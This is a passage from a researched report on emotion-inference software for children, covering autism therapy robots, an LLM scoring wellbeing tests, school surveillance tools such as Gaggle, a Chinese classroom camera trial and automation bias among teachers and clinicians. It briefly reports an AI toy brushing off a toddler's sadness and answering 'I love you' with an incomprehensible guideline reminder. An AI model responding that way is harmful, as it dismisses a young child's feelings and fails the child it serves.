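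There is some evidence that the robots help. Wrobel, Bartl-Pokorny and colleagues (2026), who wrote EMBOA's final guidelines, cite a review of 19 randomised trials, about two thirds of which reported positive results. They also cite a pooled analysis of 12 trials in which robots improved social functioning but not emotional or motor functioning. In *Challenges in Observing the Emotions of Children with Autism*, Erol Barkana, Bartl-Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe another randomised trial, which found minimal differences between children who worked with a robot and children who worked only with people. They also point out that most studies of robots in autism therapy did not use emotion inference. Those studies therefore cannot show whether a robot would help more if it estimated the child's feelings.

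Landowska and colleagues examined 50 papers closely for EMBOA's literature review, but only 17 studies had tested emotion inference methods on autistic children. Most of these involved one to seven children. Apart from one that used recordings of 35 children, none included more than 14 autistic children. Girls made up 18% of the participants in the studies that reported sex, and four of the 17 studies did not give the children's ages.

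Therapists usually supplied the emotion labels in these studies. In one study, their labels matched those of parents or other caregivers about 83% of the time. In another, autistic children's own reports agreed only partly with the therapists' labels, which the researchers used to train the software. Software trained this way might be good enough for a robot to choose its next game, but an attentive therapist would learn little new from it.

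EMBOA also recorded 33 autistic children, aged 2 to 12, in therapy centres in North Macedonia, Turkey, Poland and the United Kingdom. The children played imitation and pointing games with Kaspar, a child-sized robot that an adult controlled. Erol Barkana and colleagues checked how often the signals needed to infer emotion were available, and found gaze data only 29% of the time and voice data only 6%. They did not test whether software could interpret the signals correctly.

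Extra sensors could fill some of these gaps, but many children dislike wearing them. In one study in the EMBOA review, 30% of the children would not wear muscle sensors on their faces. Erol Barkana and colleagues recommend training a separate model for each child, because autistic children differ so much in how they express emotion. This would be difficult because therapy produces little data on each child. Some children in their study attended only one session, and none attended more than 11.

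Wrobel and colleagues write that reliable emotion recognition for autistic children does not exist yet. They base this on the 2022 review, so it may not apply to the newest models.

Researchers also disagree about what a therapy robot should detect. Landowska and colleagues found that happiness was the most common target in the studies they reviewed, but they think engagement matters more for therapy. *Measuring Engagement in Robot-Assisted Therapy for Autistic Children* describes a detector that treats pleasant feelings and high arousal as signs of engagement. This rule could classify a child calmly absorbed in a task as disengaged and a child excited about something outside the window as engaged.

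Showing the therapist the estimate immediately can limit the harm from such errors. *Understanding Emotions in Children with Developmental Disabilities during Robot Therapy Using EDA* describes sessions with the small humanoid robot NAO. EDA stands for electrodermal activity, or changes in how well the skin conducts electricity. The robot estimated the child's emotion by itself and signalled the result with the lights in its eyes. A therapist who thought the estimate was wrong could take over with a keypad. An uncorrected error might lead the robot to choose an unsuitable activity, but the therapist would be there to see the child's reaction.

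In *FECTS*, Wan, Deng and colleagues (2022) developed an app that trains autistic children to match, infer and imitate happy, sad, angry and fearful faces. While the child imitates an expression, the app rates the imitation and the child's attention. It then uploads the training record to a cloud database, where therapists and parents can follow the child's progress. Such records could help therapists plan the next session and parents practise at home, but they can also make errors last longer.

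However, a child may get a low imitation score because they didn't understand the task, didn't want to do it, or made the expression in a way the classifier didn't recognise. The last explanation is especially plausible for autistic children, whose expressions often differ from those of other children. On a progress chart, all three would look like a failure to learn. A therapist who was in the room might know the reason, but one reading the chart months later would not.

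Wan and colleagues tested the system on ten children aged 3 to 8, each for one 20-minute session a day over four days. A trial this small and short can show whether children will use the system, but not whether it improves their lives. Many other products have even less evidence. The charity Autism Speaks lists nearly 700 apps for autism, and according to a count that Wan and colleagues cite, only 4.9% of them were labelled as supported by clinical evidence.

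### Software that scores a child's wellbeing

Scoring wellbeing is the most ambitious use because the result concerns a child's mental health rather than a momentary expression. Abbasi, Dogan and colleagues (2025) tested it at the University of Cambridge in *Robot-Led Vision Language Model Wellbeing Assessment of Children*. A NAO robot showed 36 children (average age 9) three cards from the Child Apperception Test and asked them to explain the pictures. Psychologists use this test to look for signs of emotional difficulty in a child's stories. For example, leaving people or objects out of a story counts in the test as a possible sign of repression or denial.

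A trained psychologist scored the stories. The researchers also gave the stories, the cards and the test manual to LLaVA-1.6, a small open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and asked it which items applied. The model did not analyse the children's faces or voices. The table adds together the boys' and girls' results from the prompts that included the child's gender.

| | Psychologist marked the item | Psychologist did not mark it | Total |
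|---|---|---|---|
| Model marked the item | 70 | 226 | 296 |
| Model did not mark it | 182 | 5,535 | 5,717 |
| Total | 252 | 5,761 | 6,013 |

The model found 28% of the items that the psychologist had marked (26% for boys and 30% for girls). Only 70 of the model's 296 marks (24%) matched the psychologist's. For an average child, the model marked about eight items, two of them correctly, and missed another five.

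The model and the psychologist agreed on 93.2% of the items, which sounds impressive. But both left most items unmarked, and two raters who marked items at random at the same rates would agree on 91.3%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

κ = (93.2 − 91.3) / (100 − 91.3) ≈ 0.22.

A program that never marked anything would agree with the psychologist on 96% of items and have a kappa of zero.

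Abbasi and colleagues also report 13% agreement on positive items, which seems to conflict with the 28%. The 13% comes from 71 matches in 536 cases, with a prompt that left out the child's gender. The paper does not define these 536 cases, and the closest total in its results is 488, the number of items that the model, the psychologist or both marked. The 13% therefore seems to measure how far the two sets of marks overlap, while the 28% is the model's sensitivity.

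The model wrongly marked 3% of the boys' unmarked items and 5% of the girls'. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that girls may have told more expressive stories. The difference is significant in their analysis (p = 0.004), but the analysis treats the items as independent even though they came from only 36 children. If the errors on two items from the same child had a correlation of just 0.02, the test statistic would fall from 2.87 to about 1.4, below the usual cut-off of 1.96. A larger study is needed to determine whether the model's error rate differs between girls and boys.

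Adding the child's age or gender to the prompt changed the answers very little. Answers from the four versions of the prompt agreed at a kappa of 0.84 or higher, so a clinic that checked only for consistency would have found no problem. The study used only one psychologist, so it is unclear how closely two would agree on these stories. Some of the disagreement between the software and the psychologist may come from the test being hard to score.

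LLaVA-1.6 is now an old model, and current ones would probably follow the test manual better, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of this test with a stronger model. The researchers chose LLaVA-1.6 partly because they could run it locally, without sending the children's stories to a company. A clinic that wanted a stronger model would have to give up this protection or pay for hardware that can run a large open model.

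The robot may be more useful as an interviewer. Abbasi and colleagues cite research in which children preferred to tell a robot, rather than a person, about being bullied. A psychologist could read what a child told the robot without any software scoring it. The researchers present the model as an aid to psychologists, but with these error rates it would save little work, because the psychologist would have to read the whole story to find the items the model missed.

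### Whose comfort the training serves

Even if the glasses and apps worked well, some people would object to what they teach. *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the neurodiversity view regards autism as a form of human variation rather than a disease to eradicate. On this view, training autistic children to read and show standard expressions makes them adapt mainly for other people's comfort, while nobody else has to learn to understand them.

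Research on misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people supports part of this objection. Reed and colleagues describe the "double-empathy problem", the idea that the two groups misread each other. If they do, training only the autistic child addresses half the problem. Teaching parents, teachers and classmates how a particular child shows distress would address the other half without software.

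The outcomes researchers choose also support the objection. The Stanford trial's one clear result came from parents' ratings, and the pilot highlighted eye contact, which may matter more to the parent than to the child. The GuessWhat trial will measure parents' stress as well as children's social skills and emotion recognition, but its listed outcomes don't include children's own reports of whether they feel better or have an easier time with others.

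Technology that tries to change how people feel has drawn a related criticism. In *From Regulation to Support*, Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of such technology in care settings and found that most designs aimed to reduce negative feelings and increase positive ones. They warn that children, who have little power in these settings, may have legitimate emotions dismissed or "corrected". For example, a therapy robot that plays a song when a child is bored might cheer the child up, but it might also override a sign that the child wants to stop. Children in EMBOA's sessions could leave at any time.

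Clinicians reply that leaving children without help can also harm them. According to Reed and colleagues, difficulty recognising emotions can harm wellbeing, friendships and school attendance. In *Fully robotic social environment for teaching and practicing affective interaction* (Soleiman, Moradi and colleagues, 2023), six children watched two parrot-like robots talk about facial expressions, and their recognition of emotions improved. One mother said that her six-year-old son did not join other children's games. A ten-year-old girl was friendly with strangers and stood too close to people, and her mother's main worry was that she could not recognise fear. These are good reasons to help, though a higher score on an expression test would not show that a child had become safer or made friends.

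The objection is stronger against teaching children to show standard expressions than against teaching them to read other people's. A child who recognises that a classmate looks annoyed can decide what to do about it. Producing an expected expression on request takes effort and may misrepresent what the child feels. A child who has learned to smile when adults expect it could also be harder to help, because they may look fine to a therapist or to software while in distress.

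Some researchers have tried to address this objection in the design of their tools. Reed and colleagues are developing their training as part of a set of tools designed with autistic people and meant to encourage mutual understanding. Landowska and colleagues argue that technology should be adapted to the child, rather than the child or the therapy to the equipment. They recommend asking at the start of a project which skill the child would gain and whether teaching it requires emotion inference.

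Future trials could also ask the children what they want from the training and whether it helped. Children who do not speak can still show that they dislike it, for example by taking the glasses off. Families in the Stanford trial used the glasses for only half the recommended time, and Green suggested that children may have found them uncomfortable or felt they interfered with natural interaction. Researchers could record such refusals as a result of the trial, not only as missing data.

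## What a label does to a child

In therapy, an adult beside the child can often catch a wrong label. A school that screens every pupil produces far more labels than its staff can check, and most of its alerts concern children who are fine. The effect on those children depends on how adults respond to the alert. Children also change their behaviour once they know a camera or program is monitoring them for signs of emotion.

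### Why false alarms fall on the same children

Suppose 30 of a school's 1,000 pupils are in distress, and the school's software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In one lesson it flags 24 of the 30, along with 97 of the other 970. Only 24 of the 121 alerts are true, a precision of about 20%. Precision was 30% in the earlier example, where 50 pupils were in distress, so the same software does worse where distress is rarer. For half of the alerts to be true at the same sensitivity, the software would need a specificity of about 97.5%, wrongly flagging no more than 24 of the 970.

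If a counsellor talks to each pupil flagged in this one lesson for half an hour, the talks take about 60 hours, of which only 12 are spent with pupils in distress.

Cameras can also run in every lesson. If the software wrongly flags 10% of the undistressed pupils each time, and the errors in one lesson are independent of those in the next, the chance that such a pupil gets at least one false alert in six lessons is

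1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47, or 47%.

But the errors tend to recur for the same children. A child who frowns while reading will frown in most lessons, and a child whose resting face the classifier labels sad has that face all day. If a tenth of the 970 pupils get a false alert in 55% of their lessons and the rest in 5%, the average is still 10%, but that tenth gets more than half of the false alerts.

| Undistressed pupils, six lessons | Independent errors | Errors concentrated on a tenth |
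|---|---|---|
| Total false alerts | 582 | 582 |
| Pupils with at least one | 455 | 327 |
| Pupils with three or more | 15 | 74 |

When the errors are concentrated on the same children, fewer children get a false alert, but about five times as many get three or more. Alerting staff only when the software flags a pupil in at least three of the six lessons is therefore less reliable. Even if this rule caught all 30 distressed pupils, about 66% of the pupils it identified would be distressed if the errors were independent, and 29% if they were concentrated. A teacher who sees the same name three times in a day will probably take the repetition as confirmation, although the software may be misreading the same frown each time.

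### Software that reads what pupils write

Nobody seems to have published false alarm rates for emotion cameras in ordinary schools. The closest measured figures are for American software that scans pupils' writing for signs of distress or violence. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes the best-known product, Gaggle. An algorithm scans what pupils type or search for on school devices and accounts. When it finds a possible sign of self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to the company's reviewers, who decide whether to alert the school. About 1,500 school districts with some six million pupils use it.

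Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework. So a little over a third deserved attention, even after the company's reviewers had screened the alerts. That is better than the 20% in the example above, as one would expect when software analyzes a child's own words.

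The Lawrence figure doesn't measure sensitivity, because nobody checked the pupils who set off no alert. Researchers who study these programs point out in a Time essay that no study has followed up flagged pupils to see whether they were at risk, or counted the at-risk pupils the software missed.

In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle issued alerts about roughly 2,200 pupils in one year, a tenth of the district's enrolment, whereas the camera in the hypothetical school flags 12% of pupils in a single lesson. At Vancouver's arts school, where pupils presumably write more about dark subjects, about one in four set off an alert. The principal's office called in one of them after she wrote a short story with a mildly violent scene.

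*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor pupils online. Ten described using AI to flag pupils' activity, but only six mentioned a team of people who review the flags. Human review would be harder with a camera that labels every pupil in every lesson.

Pupils can sometimes disprove an alert about something they wrote or made, but a child whom software has labelled "angry" has no record of how they felt to show that the label is wrong. When Gaggle flagged a Lawrence photography class for nudity and deleted the pictures from the pupils' accounts, some pupils used copies on their own devices to show that it was a false alarm.

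Nine current and former Lawrence pupils sued the district in August 2025, alleging that the monitoring violated their privacy and press freedom. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the district has since switched to another monitoring product without announcing it. A jury trial is due in January 2027.

### Punishment

Teachers report that schools use monitoring software for discipline more often than for help. In a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, 78% of teachers whose schools used such software said it had helped identify pupils for discipline, and 54% said it had connected pupils with a counsellor, therapist or social worker (Education Week, 2022). Some of this gap is to be expected, because the software also looks for things like nudity and threats. Still, a school that buys a system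 to find unhappy children may end up using it to punish them.

In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 44% of teachers said monitoring had led the police to contact pupils. One reason may be that some schools route alerts to the police outside school hours.

In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Her school's monitoring software, Gaggle, flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

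The software had found a real message, but the rest of the chat made clear that it was a joke. Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left little chance for an adult to read the whole conversation. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school should have treated the message as a teachable moment. An emotion label gives staff even less context than a message, since it has no text for them to reread.

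Human review of an alert protects a child only if it happens before anyone acts on the alert. *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) describes a 2025 case in Baltimore in which software that looks for weapons on camera flagged a 16-year-old's bag of chips. A school officer reviewed the alert and found no threat, but the principal had already called the police, who pointed guns at the boy and handcuffed him.

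Emotion and attention labels would more often lead to smaller punishments, such as a reprimand or a lower mark for participation. R Street Institute's *The Danger of Facial Recognition in Our Children's Classrooms* argues that attention scoring treats a wandering mind as a choice, although minds wander even when people are trying to concentrate. The scoring also penalises children who avoid eye contact or don't make the expressions the algorithm scores highly. An autistic pupil may listen best while looking at the floor, and a reprimand would discourage a habit that helps them learn.

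This would add to existing disparities in discipline. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Off Task* (2023) found that pupils with formal disability support plans reported higher rates of discipline from monitoring, and that LGBTQ+ pupils still faced more discipline than their classmates. These surveys can't show whether the software made more errors about these pupils or staff reacted more harshly to its alerts.

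### Needless referrals and lasting records

A false alert about distress can be harmless if the counsellor has time for a friendly conversation and treats the alert as a reason to ask how things are going. Chele Pierce, a counsellor in Vancouver, welcomes false alerts because they let her meet pupils she doesn't know yet.

A more severe consequence is compulsory psychiatric examination. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law for people who pose a risk to themselves or others. Some of these children may have been in real danger, but the public figures don't show how many. Sam Boyd of the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember such an examination as traumatic and damaging.

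An alert may change how a child understands their own feelings. *Early interventions for self-harm among children and young people*, a review of school and primary-care programmes, discusses a hypothesis by the psychologists Foulkes and Andrews that mental health campaigns lead some people to interpret mild or passing distress as a disorder. In their account, this belief changes how people see themselves and behave, which can make the symptoms worse. Teenagers may be especially susceptible because they are prone to brooding and peer influence.

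The hypothesis concerns awareness campaigns, so it applies to software only by analogy. But unlike a poster about anxiety, an alert singles out one pupil, and it may seem objective because a machine produced it. Even a well-meant programme for a whole school can do slight harm. In a trial of mindfulness lessons with 8,376 pupils in 84 British schools, which the review also cites, the lessons brought no benefit on the main outcomes, and the pupils who took them did marginally worse on five secondary ones.

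Records can prolong the effect of an error. In the example with concentrated errors, a child whom the software wrongly flags in 55% of lessons gets about 198 false alerts in a term of 360 lessons, compared with 18 for a child with a 5% rate. A new teacher who opens the first child's file sees what looks like a history of distress. Guangping county's plan to keep a running mental-health file on every pupil would create this risk for any child whom its headbands regularly misread.

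A Florida school district shared pupils' grades and attendance with the police, who used them to list possible future criminals. The district ended the arrangement after 30 organisations campaigned against it. Ray and Boitey warn that such a list can be self-fulfilling, because officers treat the listed children with suspicion, and the children come to distrust the police and withdraw. A file of "angry" labels could likewise lead teachers to treat a pupil with suspicion.

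An accurate alert can do harm too. At least six Vancouver pupils may have been outed to school staff because they had written about being gay or transgender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023, even though most staff surveyed had found it helpful.

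### Distress that looks calm on the screen

The software in the hypothetical school also misses six of the 30 distressed pupils. Staff get no alert to act on for these pupils, so the errors go unrecorded. The classifiers in the earlier tests often labelled children's sad and angry faces "neutral", and seeing a pupil labelled neutral or calm may persuade a worried teacher to wait.

How much a calm label should reassure a teacher depends on the child. Suppose a teacher thinks a withdrawn pupil is as likely to be in distress as not. If the software flags 80% of children in distress and wrongly flags 10% of the others, a calm label should lower the teacher's estimate from 50% to 18%. But if this pupil hides their feelings so well that the software would flag their distress only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 47%. The label is then almost useless, and the teacher usually can't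 know which case applies.

More alerts don't help if a school fails to act on what it already knows. Schools in Owasso, Oklahoma, received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in the 2023–24 school year, including 168 for harassment and 281 for suicide. A nonbinary teenager at the district's high school died by suicide in 2024 after relentless bullying. Federal investigators later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" when some families reported sexual harassment directly to the school.

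### Cases where an alert helped

Some alerts do identify children whom nobody else had noticed. A Vancouver counsellor who receives three or four a month said the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases, and families often had not known about the problem. Lawrence officials say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. School staff and health care providers also described successes in interviews with researchers at RAND, an American research institute, according to K-12 Dive.

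Gaggle said it had saved 1,408 lives in one year. According to Education Week (2021), the company based that number on school district reports, flagged content containing a "clear and definitive" suicide plan, or both. A written plan is a good reason to act at once, but many people who make one don't go on to die by suicide, so counting each plan as a life saved exaggerates the benefit.

RAND's 2023 report found "scant evidence" of benefits or risks from monitoring, and Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that it lowers suicide rates or violence. It is therefore unclear whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, roughly the cost of one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND report, said that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors.

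These successes don't transfer easily to emotion cameras. A typed suicide plan gives an adult something specific to ask the pupil about, but a "sad" label doesn't show the cause and may only reflect the pupil's resting face.

### The trial at Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School

The best-known test of an emotion camera in class took place in 2018 at Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School in eastern China, with equipment from Hikvision, a large maker of surveillance cameras. Moon reports in *Pay attention at the back* that the head teacher, Ni Ziyuan, said the system would show who was concentrating and whose mind was wandering.

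The Los Angeles Times article *At this Chinese school, Big Brother was watching students* describes a camera system that sorted each pupil's expression into one of seven categories and used the results to keep a running score for each pupil and each class. When a score reached a set level, the system alerted the teacher, who was supposed to act, for example by talking to a pupil who seemed disengaged or moody. The school did not ask pupils or their parents for consent.

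The software also recorded six behaviours, such as reading, raising a hand or lying on the desk, according to Sixth Tone's *Camera Above the Classroom*. A screen on the classroom wall showed pupils their scores, and a larger one in the hallway showed the classes ranked by attention. A child's classmates, as well as the teacher, could therefore see a wrong label.

Pupils learned to fake their expressions. Chu Haotian, 17, said some classmates pretended to be very focused, and others said the trick was to look straight ahead no matter how tired they were or how boring the lesson was. Zhu Juntao, also 17, pushed up the corners of his mouth with his fingers to show a reporter what an angry pupil had to do. He added, "Even though you're a good student, you may not have a good expression."

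One pupil told Sixth Tone that he and his classmates didn't dare nap or even yawn, and that during breaks they all collapsed on their desks and slept. Such a class would look more attentive on the screen than before, even though the pupils were putting their energy into staying awake rather than into the lesson.

After parents complained, the school suspended the cameras. They had run for about two months and monitored only the tenth grade. The deputy principal, Zhang Guanchao, hoped to bring them back that September and later said the system had positive effects. Sixth Tone gives no figures for these effects, and higher scores would not have been evidence of learning, because pupils were acting for the cameras.

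All this comes from a handful of pupils who spoke to journalists, so it shows how pupils adapted but not how many did. Pupils also resisted at Chifeng No. 4 Middle School in Inner Mongolia, which used a rival system from Hanwang. It photographed the class once a second and gave each pupil a weekly score that parents could see on their phones. A Hanwang manager, asked what pupils thought of the product, said "They hate it," and the day before their final exams, pupils at the school unplugged the cameras.

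### Masking and trust

Masking makes a screening system less accurate, mainly by lowering its sensitivity. Suppose that half of the 30 distressed pupils in the hypothetical school learn to look cheerful on camera. The software then flags 12 of the 30. The 97 false alerts remain, so precision falls from 20% to 11%. A supplier's accuracy test won't show this drop if the children tested had no reason to hide their feelings.

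Nobody seems to have measured masking under a classroom emotion camera, perhaps because few researchers have studied such systems in live use. Pupils can't adapt to software that analyses old recordings. The Technical University of Munich's *Artificial intelligence in classroom management* (2026) summarises a review of 104 studies published between 2000 and 2022, of which only 29% described a system that worked in real time.

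There is more evidence on text monitoring. THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021) reports a survey in which 60% of students said they don't share their true thoughts online because they know someone is monitoring them. The survey relies on self-reports and doesn't show whether distressed students hold back more than others. The Vancouver counsellor has seen pupils hold back, though, and said they find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. In Owasso, a teenager who said she was "too scared to be curious" stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period.

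Children can also lose trust in the adults who receive the alerts. In *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, about a quarter of parents whose monitoring app had sent them a suicide risk alert said it had damaged their child's trust in them. According to the study, children usually get mental health care only after they tell someone what is wrong, so a child who stops confiding may lose that route to help. The parents reported this soon after an alert, and their children might have given a higher or lower figure.

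*Emotional connectedness and adolescent help-seeking behavior for mental health problems* reports that the teenagers it studied could find it easier to talk to someone they were not close to, such as a school counsellor, as long as the conversation was confidential and they controlled what they shared. A system that sends a counsellor an alert takes that control away before the conversation starts. In Durham, a teacher promised a pupil confidentiality for an assignment about mental health, unaware that the school was testing Gaggle. The software then alerted officials to something private the pupil had disclosed.

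Hasty adult reactions to alerts also escalated pupils' responses, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology (2023). The Center cites earlier research in which only 31% of teachers at monitored schools had received guidance on using the software privately and securely.

A middle school pupil near Seattle, possibly a victim of trafficking, asked for help by writing messages on a monitored school account. The pupil knew that a member of staff would read them and chose what to reveal, which a camera that estimates feelings from a child's face doesn't allow.

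### When the system answers the child directly

So far, an adult has stood between the label and the child, but toys and chatbots respond to the child directly, so an error affects the child immediately. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* summarises a 2026 study by Cambridge researchers of talking toys for children up to the age of five. The researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy that converses using generative AI. They then interviewed each child and a parent, with a drawing activity to help the child talk. They also surveyed early-years educators and held workshops with practitioners and charity leaders.

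When a three-year-old told the toy "I'm sad", it replied that it was "a happy little bot", suggested keeping the fun going and asked what to talk about next. The researchers note that this may have signalled to the child that their sadness was unimportant. A five-year-old who said "I love you" got a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided".

The two replies went wrong for different reasons. According to Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns*, the toy misheard the first child's words as "you're sad", so it answered as if the child were talking about the toy. Better emotion inference from text would not have helped, because the text was already wrong. The toy also sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's. In the second case, it seems to have heard correctly, but a safety rule produced a reply that a five-year-old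 could not understand. Jenny Gibson, who co-led the study, suggested the toy could instead call the remark sweet, explain that it doesn't have feelings like the child's, and offer a hug.

The study covered only 14 children and one toy, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often, and newer toys may make fewer of them. The failures matter because a three-year-old is unlikely to realise that the toy misheard, whereas a counsellor who gets a false alert can ask the child what is going on. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, warned that children may tell a toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult, and then get comfort from neither. An adult was nearby during the study, but that won't always be the case in a child's bedroom.

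Software for older children can reduce this risk by checking its inference with the child. *Alongside*, a wellness chatbot for schools, screens what pupils type for signs of self-harm, abuse or violence. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* explains that when the chatbot detects a possible sign, it tells the pupil that it is concerned and asks whether it understood correctly. If the pupil confirms a severe issue, the chatbot asks about its severity, gives the number of a crisis line, helps write a safety plan and notifies school staff. If the pupil says no, a clinician reviews the chat within 24 hours.

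This gives the pupil a chance to correct a false alarm before the school hears about it, and the clinician may catch a pupil who denies real distress. But a day is a long wait if the danger is immediate. The method also requires a child who can read and answer the question, which rules out most users of a toy like Gabbo. For those children, the Cambridge researchers recommend limiting how much the toys encourage confiding and keeping them in shared family rooms where a parent can hear the conversation.

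## How teachers, therapists and parents come to rely on the output

Most emotion inference systems report to an adult, who has to decide whether to believe the label. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission and omission errors. A teacher makes a commission error by phoning a parent about a pupil labelled "distressed" who was only squinting at the board, and an omission error by taking the lack of an alert as a reason not to ask a withdrawn pupil what is wrong.

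Both errors can be very common. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which people worked with a reliable but imperfect automated aid. They missed 55% of the events that the aid failed to report and followed its wrong instructions nearly every time, doing worse than people without the aid.

### Why emotion labels are easy to accept

People defer more to a system when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Teachers can easily check AI feedback on a pupil's work by comparing it with the work itself. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) analysed 1,349 pieces of AI feedback that 117 teachers had edited, and found that the teachers often shortened the text substantially. It also cites earlier work in which teachers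 did not treat AI feedback as authoritative. But a teacher who doubts the label "anxious" can compare it only with their own impression of the child, which seeing the label may already have changed.

Correcting a label also takes time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction required extra effort. Paying people more may not solve this. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference to how well people corrected AI suggestions. A teacher with a class to run has even less reason to stop and question a label.

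Teachers also rarely find out whether an emotion label was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got no feedback on errors relied on bad assistants as much as on good ones. They noticed that the good assistants made fewer false statements, but this didn't change how often they followed the advice.

### What teachers and clinicians do with wrong output

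Nobody seems to have run an experiment that gave teachers, therapists or parents correct and incorrect emotion labels for children and measured how the adults responded. The closest evidence comes from marking, AI-text detection and diagnosis.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) randomly assigned 1,339 Greek teachers to review schoolwork wrongly marked 5 out of 10, with the mark attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 in the version marked too harshly and 2 in the version marked too leniently.

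In the harsh version, the teachers' own marks were 1.4 points from the fair mark on average when the 5 came from a "colleague", and 1.6 points when it came from "AI". The difference was about 14% before adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds and 22% after it, or 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). In the lenient version, the source made no significant difference.

The mark itself had a larger effect than its source. It was three points off, and teachers corrected only about half of that error on average, whoever they thought had given the mark. The gap between the harsh and lenient versions still matters for emotion inference. If a critical label such as "disengaged" works like a harsh mark, teachers may be slower to overrule it than a flattering one, though nobody has tested this.

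The way a system presents its output can also change an adult's judgement. For *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) asked 214 university teachers to mark the same student paper. Each teacher also saw a report from a fictitious AI detector, which gave the share of AI-written text as either 7% or 87%. Half of the reports showed four ordinary sentences in red, with an instruction to review them. The table shows the average mark out of 100.

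| Share of AI text in the report | No highlighting | Red highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| 87% | 60.6 | 51.6 |

Teachers who believe a student used AI may reasonably give a lower mark for originality, but these teachers also gave lower ratings for language and logical structure, although every word was the same. They were also more inclined to intervene, for example by asking the student to explain how they wrote the paper. Their average inclination rose from 3.4 with the mildest report to 5.7 with the most alarming one, on a seven-point scale. The experiment used only one paper and an extreme contrast between percentages, so the effect of a typical report is probably smaller. A classroom display that shows "angry, 87%" in red would also combine a high percentage with an alarming color.

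The closest study of clinicians who work with children is small. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave each of 21 clinicians and trainees the records of four real children and asked whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, software underlined sentences that matched the diagnostic criteria and suggested a conclusion.

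| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees who decided correctly | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Qualified clinicians who decided correctly | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |

Four decisions are too few to show that trainees always follow wrong advice. On one of the two cases the software got wrong, people working without it were right only half the time. If each trainee had a 50% chance of being right, all four would be wrong about 6% of the time. Participants also tended to be more confident with the software (p = 0.058). However, their overall accuracy was 57% with it and 67% without it, and this difference was not significant.

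Experience only partly protects people from relying on wrong output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Something similar could happen in a school if a new system did well in its first weeks and staff then stopped questioning it.

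Other studies find much less automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was weak or absent.

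The best reason to expect teachers to do better than the mammogram readers is that they know their pupils. However, the Greek teachers were also doing a familiar task, and they had a checklist, and no classroom can provide one for feelings. Rejecting correct output can also do harm, since a counsellor who has learned to ignore alerts will ignore the true ones too.

### When the output concerns an emotion

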